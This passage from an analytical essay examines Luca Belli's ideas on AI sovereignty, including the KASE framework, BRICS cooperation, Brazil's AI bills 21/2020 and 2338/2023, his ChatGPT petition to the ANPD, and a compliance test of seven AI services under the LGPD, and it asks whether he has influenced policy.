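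For countries that cannot build a layer themselves, Belli and Bhinder propose "cooperative digital sovereignty". A government assesses its position on each enabler, builds where that is realistic and useful, and pools resources with others elsewhere. In their example, a medium-sized country cannot afford cloud infrastructure on the scale of the largest companies. It instead pays for research centers and for AI in its most important sectors, and gets computing power from a regional supercomputer or several competing cloud providers. Governments could also buy equipment jointly and share data under compatible rules.

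### Does KASE measure anything?

So far KASE works as a checklist, though Belli and Bhinder reject that word because the enablers depend on one another. They combine the twelve enablers with five kinds of government action (governance, regulation, industrial policy, training and international cooperation) in a table of 60 cells, each with a suggested measure. Regulation is both an enabler and a kind of action, so one cell pairs it with itself. Belli and Bhinder disclose that they used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to help fill out the framework, and say that they reviewed all the output.

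None of the cells gives a threshold for how much is enough. For cloud computing, a usable threshold might be the time and money a ministry would need to move its services to another provider. Without such thresholds, two officials could apply the tests for sovereignty-washing to the same contract and reach opposite conclusions. Belli calls for metrics and audits in the Carnegie essay but does not supply any. The DCO report proposes a toolkit for comparing national capabilities, but countries would assess themselves, and a government that has spent heavily on a "sovereign" project has an obvious reason to rate it favorably.

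Outsiders have already tried a rougher measure. Tanner and colleagues sorted countries by how many layers they lead in, using their own judgment and data on things like data centers and large AI systems. They put Brazil in the residual group of "other countries". But their ranking measures leadership, and a country that leads in no layer could still be able to switch suppliers easily.

### How is this different from "managed interdependence"?

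Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, argue that almost no country can control a complete AI stack. Even the United States relies on Taiwan for advanced chips and imports nearly all its critical minerals. A country that tries may duplicate existing work and end up with expensive systems that perform worse. They instead recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government considers each layer separately. It asks whether a disruption there would stall the rest of the stack, whether it could improve its position within about three to five years, and whether real alternatives exist. If there are none, it asks how it could reduce the risk of relying on others.

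Belli can reply that he never recommended self-sufficiency. He rejected "AI autarchy" in 2023, though he also called a full AI sovereignty stack an ideal for all countries to strive for. In 2026 he called self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries". He and the Brookings team now recommend many of the same things, including using several suppliers, adopting common standards and open models, and investing in a few chosen areas.

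The remaining disagreement is about which kinds of dependence are acceptable. A 2024 partnership between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 is an example. G42 keeps ownership of the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft has operational control and runs the cloud services. Tanner and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a US company control over many decisions, but they present similar data center agreements between the United States and Gulf countries as giving the local partners agency. Belli and Bhinder apply a stricter test, under which cooperation counts toward sovereignty only if it builds domestic capability or secures the conditions for independent choice. Local ownership of the physical infrastructure does neither by itself.

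Tanner and colleagues worry mostly about wasted investment and divided markets, so they expect a government to justify building its own system. Belli starts from colonial history and the power of a few firms. He therefore thinks dependence is what a government should have to justify, and he is more willing to use industrial policy. Neither side is entirely disinterested. Brookings receives money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, though it says that donations do not influence its findings. The DCO report, co-written by a DCO official, concludes that the DCO is "uniquely positioned" to play a significant role in putting cooperative digital sovereignty into practice.

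### Sovereignty for the state or for its people?

In his original definition, Belli does not specify who inside a country should hold the power. A government that understands, develops and regulates AI in order to monitor its citizens would meet this definition. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI can become a tool of digital authoritarianism, and CyberBRICS's own research includes an example.

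In 2025 *The African Journal of Information and Communication* published the project's study of Russia by A. Ignatov and D. Kerimi. Belli summarizes Russia's approach as putting security first, with tight control over information and data and close links between military and civilian industry. He thinks it may hold back civilian innovation and leave consumers poorly protected. Introducing the study in *How are BRICS countries building AI sovereignty?*, Belli (2025) accepts that governments can co-opt AI sovereignty for "securitisation and control agendas" and gives Russia as the example.

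He is less direct about China. In a 2025 paper written for the *Chinese Journal of Cyberspace*, he attributes China's advance controls on AI to concern for political and social stability. He credits the Chinese model with reducing technological dependence but does not discuss how those controls restrict free expression. He does note the spread of surveillance technology in India and the constitutional rights that underlie South Africa's approach.

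The rights test in the DCO report is his best answer to this objection, and it would be stronger as part of the definition. The problem is more pressing because one of the report's new enablers is "cognitive-informational resilience", the capacity to detect and resist foreign attempts to manipulate public debate. A government could easily use it to justify silencing critics. Belli and Bhinder say such measures must respect freedom of expression, but they leave enforcement to the same governments.

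### Could the BRICS countries pool their resources?

The BRICS countries have cooperated on at least one digital treaty. Russia and China proposed the UN convention on cybercrime, India backed it, and Brazil did much to broker agreement. Belli counts the convention among the group's greatest achievements in digital policy, but concedes that its broad scope could make surveillance and repression easier. Agreeing on a text is also much easier than sharing scarce chips.

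In July 2025 the group's leaders adopted a joint statement on AI at their summit in Rio. They called for fair access to computing, open-source cooperation and a central role for the United Nations, and affirmed each member's right to regulate AI in its own way. Belli sees the statement as groundwork for a common approach, but his account mentions no shared computing center or budget.

The members' interests diverge. Tanner and colleagues rate China a leader in every layer of the stack, so a BRICS pool would probably rest on Chinese technology, and Brazil might exchange one dependence for another. India cooperates on critical minerals with the United States, Japan and Australia, and the Emirates rely on American chips. Sanctions and export controls make it risky for some members to share equipment with others. Belli sees the group's variety as an asset because countries can try different rules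 and copy what works. That is a good argument for exchanging ideas, but joint purchasing requires members to want the same equipment and trust whoever runs it. He acknowledges in the Carnegie essay that unequal and competing countries find it hard to sustain cooperation, and his most detailed plan for pooling resources is for the DCO, not BRICS.

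## What AI rules does he want, and has he influenced policy?

Belli considers regulation one of the conditions for AI sovereignty. He favors rules that protect people from harmful systems. In his view, the duties of developers and operators should grow with the risk, and outsiders should be able to audit high-risk systems. He also wants rules that keep customers, including governments, from depending on one supplier. In his September 2026 essay for Carnegie, he asks governments to require data portability, interoperability, open standards, transparent procurement and fair access to critical infrastructure.

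Suppose a city buys an AI system to screen applications for housing benefit. A wrong refusal could cause a family to lose its home, so the system would presumably count as high-risk, and an auditor could examine how it reaches its results. The city would publish the terms of the purchase. When the contract ended, the supplier would have to hand over the city's records in a standard format, so that a competitor could take over without starting again.

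Belli does not expect such rules to be enough on their own. He concedes in the essay that regulation cannot remove the advantages the largest firms get from capital, chips and data. He also wants public money for research laboratories, specialized computing and models for particular sectors, so that the city has other suppliers to choose from. The city also needs staff who can understand the audit.

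### An earlier AI bill

Belli's most detailed work on AI legislation concerns Bill 21/2020, which the Senate has since replaced. The bill had only ten articles when it reached the Senate in September 2021. In *AI Regulation in Brazil*, Belli, Gaspar and Curzi (2022) found the wish for a light law understandable but objected that the bill was vague about risk assessment and oversight.

They also criticized its liability rules, which by default would have required a victim to show that a developer or operator acted with intent or negligence. An ordinary person may not know that an AI system made the decision, let alone which company in the chain caused the fault. Roman jurists called such a demand *probatio diabolica*, an impossible proof. Belli and his co-authors wanted different liability regimes depending on how risky and autonomous the system is, what each company did and how vulnerable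 the user is. After similar criticism at public hearings, the deputies had already added strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for consumer cases.

The bill also conflicted with the LGPD, which prohibits the use of personal data for unlawful or abusive discrimination, while the bill only called for companies to "mitigate" the possibility. Under the LGPD, anyone affected by a fully automated decision can ask which criteria produced it. The bill limited this right to systems that might seriously endanger fundamental rights, and even then to general criteria. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's software could have ended up with weaker rights than before.

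Scaling duties to risk can also mean removing some of them. Another bill, from 2019, would have required human supervision of every automated decision. Belli and his co-authors rejected this requirement as a needless burden on low-risk systems.

They compare Brazil's approach with the Collingridge dilemma, a problem in technology policy. While a technology is new, lawmakers don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, it is too widespread to change easily. The article argues that Brazil failed on both counts, because lawmakers made little use of the evidence experts had already given them and then proposed a law that would have had little effect.

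### Transparency and accountability

*The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* collects papers from the Internet Governance Forum's coalition on data and AI governance. The coalition grew out of a summer school that CTS-FGV organized in 2023. Springer Nature has published the collection, according to news that De Silva - Mitchell forwarded in February 2026 (*New Book*).

In the introduction to *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability*, Belli and Gaspar (2025) call it "unacceptable" that governments demand transparency without defining it. They want "meaningful" transparency, with specific criteria for what a company must disclose and in what form. This is meant to make accountability possible, which they take to include oversight, audits and a way for people to obtain redress. They consider risk-based regulation necessary but not sufficient, because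 it does not give a country data, computing power or engineers.

Another contributor, the legal scholar Rolf Weber, argues that transparency and accountability are not enough and that lawmakers should add auditability and "observability". Belli and Gaspar already count audits as part of accountability, so the disagreement is partly about vocabulary. A chapter on supply chains addresses the harder question of who should answer for harm when one company builds a general-purpose model and another builds a product on it. It proposes considering how the developer released the model, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can still correct or withdraw it, while one that has published the model for download mostly cannot.

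In the collection's preface, Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN special rapporteur on privacy, notes concerns that vested interests could influence evaluations under the European Union's AI Act. Belli's proposal faces the same risk if AI companies choose and pay their own auditors.

Belli and Gaspar expect technical standards to turn legal principles into instructions that engineers can follow. Without such standards, they argue, even a company that wants to comply may not know how. The LGPD entitles people to "clear and adequate information" about an automated decision, but it does not explain how to provide this when a model weighs a huge number of variables. In 2022 Belli and his co-authors found that the ANPD had given no guidance on how to do so.

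Belli doubts that passing a law achieves much in itself. He says the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, has so few resources that it seems "ineffective by design". Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, requires companies to build security into their systems, but he says the ANPD punished nobody for breaching this duty in its first four years, even as security incidents multiplied.

His argument implies that if Brazil cannot enforce the duties it already has, adding audits, portability and interoperability could simply produce more rules that nobody enforces. In *Good and Bad Practices in AI Regulation*, an undated set of slides, Belli advises lawmakers to start with existing law, debate new rules widely, try out prototypes and concentrate on implementation.

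### The ChatGPT petition

Belli tried this approach himself in 2023. In May he published an article arguing that ChatGPT broke the LGPD, and he petitioned the ANPD to act against its developer, OpenAI. According to *Data Protection and Large Language Models* (2023), a summary by the law firm BMA Advogados, he alleged that OpenAI gave people too little information, lacked a legal basis for processing their data and did not respect their rights. It had also failed to appoint a data protection officer, who answers questions and complaints about personal data.

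The authority's response was modest. In July 2023 it told the Brazilian fact-checking outlet Aos Fatos that it had received two requests about ChatGPT: an individual's petition about a right that OpenAI had not properly honored, and a complaint about a possible data leak. The reply, ANPD's *Reportagem sobre fiscalização chat GPT* (2023), names neither sender, but the petition was probably Belli's. The ANPD was only monitoring the two requests, a stage that may or may not lead to an inspection. It did have a case open, but it had opened that case because of a press report about a leak, and was examining only the extent of the leak and OpenAI's duty to report it.

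In October 2023 BMA Advogados found no official mention of an investigation on the authority's website, and no final decision on the petition is known. Italy's regulator had acted much faster, suspending ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data in March 2023. By the end of April, OpenAI had added information about how it used data, ways for people to object, and age checks.

In May 2025, Brazil's federal prosecutors recommended that OpenAI warn users when an answer contains material that the model generated rather than took from a verified source, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil*. Like Belli's earlier petition, the recommendation relied on the LGPD, but it addressed a different complaint, and nothing connects the two.

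### Testing seven AI services

In April 2025 the center published a broader test, *IA Generativa e LGPD* (Belli, Kremer and colleagues, 2025), which checked seven AI services against 14 yes-or-no questions drawn from the LGPD and the ANPD's rules. Belli and his colleagues chose services with many downloads and added Meta AI, partly because Brazilian operators often exempt Meta's apps from data allowances. Five researchers separately read each company's privacy policy and related documents.

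| Requirement | Services that met it, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Name the company responsible for the data | 7 |
| Publish the privacy policy in Portuguese | 5 |
| Say which countries receive the data | 3 |
| State a legal basis for using publicly available data | 3 |
| Name the data protection officer | 2 |
| Describe specific security measures | 2 |
| List all the rights that the LGPD gives people | 1 |
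| Transfer data abroad by a method the LGPD allows | 1 |

No service met all 14 requirements. Claude, Gemini and Meta AI each met 11, ChatGPT 9, Copilot 8, Grok 6 and DeepSeek 5. By then, OpenAI had dealt with part of Belli's complaint. Its documents now gave a legal basis for using publicly available data and a way to contact the data protection officer, but they still did not name the officer or list all of people's rights.

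The test measures only what companies disclose, so a company with a flawless policy could still be misusing data. It also weights a missing name the same as a missing legal basis. Even so, the test is the clearest example of the specific transparency criteria Belli wants, and a regulator with few staff could repeat it cheaply.

### Bill 2338/2023

In 2022, the Senate appointed 18 jurists, who held hearings on the earlier AI bills and wrote a new text. This became Bill 2338 in May 2023 (Future of Privacy Forum's *Insights into Brazil’s AI Bill and its Interaction with Data Protection Law*). The Senate approved an amended version in December 2024, and the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies (Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025)).

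The Senate's text prohibits systems of "excessive risk", such as social scoring by public authorities. Systems of "high risk", including many used in hiring and medical diagnosis, carry extra duties. Everyone has the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system and not to suffer discrimination from it. People affected by a high-risk system can also ask for an explanation, contest the result and seek human review. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a note by the law firm MJAB, companies must assess the risk beforehand, especially for generative and general-purpose AI.

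The bill exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, provided that they comply with consumer, environmental and data protection law. It also exempts services that only store or carry data for AI systems. The text has twenty founding principles, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*. The law firm Covington reported in November 2024 that the Senate committee's draft made the ANPD the regulator.

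The Chamber has been slower. Its president, Hugo Motta, said in June 2026 that deputies were still working on their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The talks matter because any changes the deputies make must go back to the Senate. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections. Meanwhile, companies had to adapt to strict requirements from the electoral court. No report of a vote has surfaced since.

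Belli appears to have written little about this bill in particular. His main comment is a short passage in his chapter on Brazil, first presented in 2023 and revised for the 2025 collection. There he calls the initiative "laudable and needed" and notes how much it takes from the EU's AI Act. He welcomes flexible wording, which can outlast changes in technology, but fears that a vague law would achieve little. If Congress leaves the details to the ANPD, the law will depend on the regulator whose weakness he has criticized most.

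### Lemos and the Goiás law

The state of Goiás passed its own AI law in 2025, while the federal bill was pending. Ronaldo Lemos, the founder of CTS-FGV, and his institute ITS Rio helped draft it. The law emphasizes open-source AI and incentives for innovation. Other states, including São Paulo and Minas Gerais, have invested in AI research hubs and innovation centers, according to Chambers.

Lemos and Belli both value open source. In the same chapter, Belli recommends it to poorer countries as a way to avoid the cost of depending on foreign software. If their texts show a disagreement, it is about what a legislature should do first. The Goiás law starts by encouraging people to build AI. Belli also wants governments to support local developers, but he wants binding duties for risky systems at the same time.

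If a company in Goiás built an open model to screen job applicants, incentives might help it compete with foreign suppliers, and outsiders could inspect the model. Bill 2338 would also give rejected applicants the right to an explanation, which neither incentives nor open code would do. But if the rules come first and cost too much to follow, there may be no local company to compete.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks from the two texts. Brazil's constitution leaves legislation on personal data to the federal Congress, so a state writing an AI law is freer to offer incentives than to create new rights over data. The Goiás law is therefore weak evidence of what Lemos would want in a national one.

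### Has Belli changed any policy?

Belli has access to policymakers. He has sat on Brazil's National Cybersecurity Committee since 2024 and on the advisory council of the government's interministerial committee for digital transformation since July 2025. According to his Tech Policy Press profile, he was invited to a World Economic Forum council on data in 2026, and the bodies that have consulted him include the International Telecommunication Union, the Council of Europe and the DCO. Thiago Moraes, who coordinates innovation and research at the ANPD, contributed to the 2025 collection.

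An effect on policy is harder to show. It would require evidence such as a draft that adopts his wording, minutes in which a committee accepts his proposal, or an official who credits him. Bill 2338 has the risk categories and rights to an explanation that Belli and his co-authors had wanted and that Bill 21/2020 lacked, but these may have come from other sources. Dozens of civil society groups had made similar criticisms, and the EU's proposal offered a ready model. Belli was not one of the 18 jurists, although Danilo Doneda, his co-author on data protection in the BRICS, was.

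It is also hard to tell how much the center influenced the government's decision in December 2023 to rewrite its AI strategy. The center had criticized the old strategy since 2021, but Belli himself describes the criticism from observers as unanimous, so he can claim only a share of the credit. In cybersecurity, a 2023 study by the center proposed a general law and a national agency, and so did a draft bill from the president's office. The study may have influenced the bill, or the two may be similar simply because Brazil had neither a law nor an agency of this kind.

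The center also worked with the foreign ministry before the BRICS summit of July 2025, organizing a series on the group's digital policies. In *AI Sovereignty in the BRICS Countries*, Belli announced a webinar in the series for 20 February. His recommended reading was mostly his own and the center's work. Brazil held the group's presidency, so the events gave his ideas an audience at a useful time. The leaders' statement on AI shares some of his themes, but these were common in international debate, and no published record shows that they came from him.

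The strongest evidence that Belli directly influenced policy concerns the Council of Europe's 2016 recommendation on net neutrality, although the evidence for his role comes from his own biography. The ChatGPT petition is the clearest counterexample, because the ANPD expressly said that neither request had prompted its proceeding. Advisory bodies often work in private, so he may have had influence that is not publicly documented.

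### Advising governments while studying them

Advisory posts can improve research by showing scholars which rules officials find workable, but they also give scholars a reason to stay on good terms with the people who appoint them. Nothing suggests that any government has dictated Belli's conclusions. He called the ANPD "ineffective by design" in 2022 and kept that description in the 2025 collection, after he had joined the cybersecurity committee.

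Much of his sharpest criticism of Brazilian policy, though, concerns the Bolsonaro administration, which produced the AI strategy he attacked. He called the Lula government's decision to revise it "enormously heartwarming". His writing about failures in digital transformation or cybersecurity, the areas in which he now advises the government, will be a better test of his independence.

A more immediate concern is that the DCO report praises the organization that published it. The reviewers Belli and Bhinder list include Gaspar, who has written with Belli for years, and the DCO's own chief of legal affairs and governance. Naming them lets readers take these ties into account, but the praise carries less weight than an outside assessment would.
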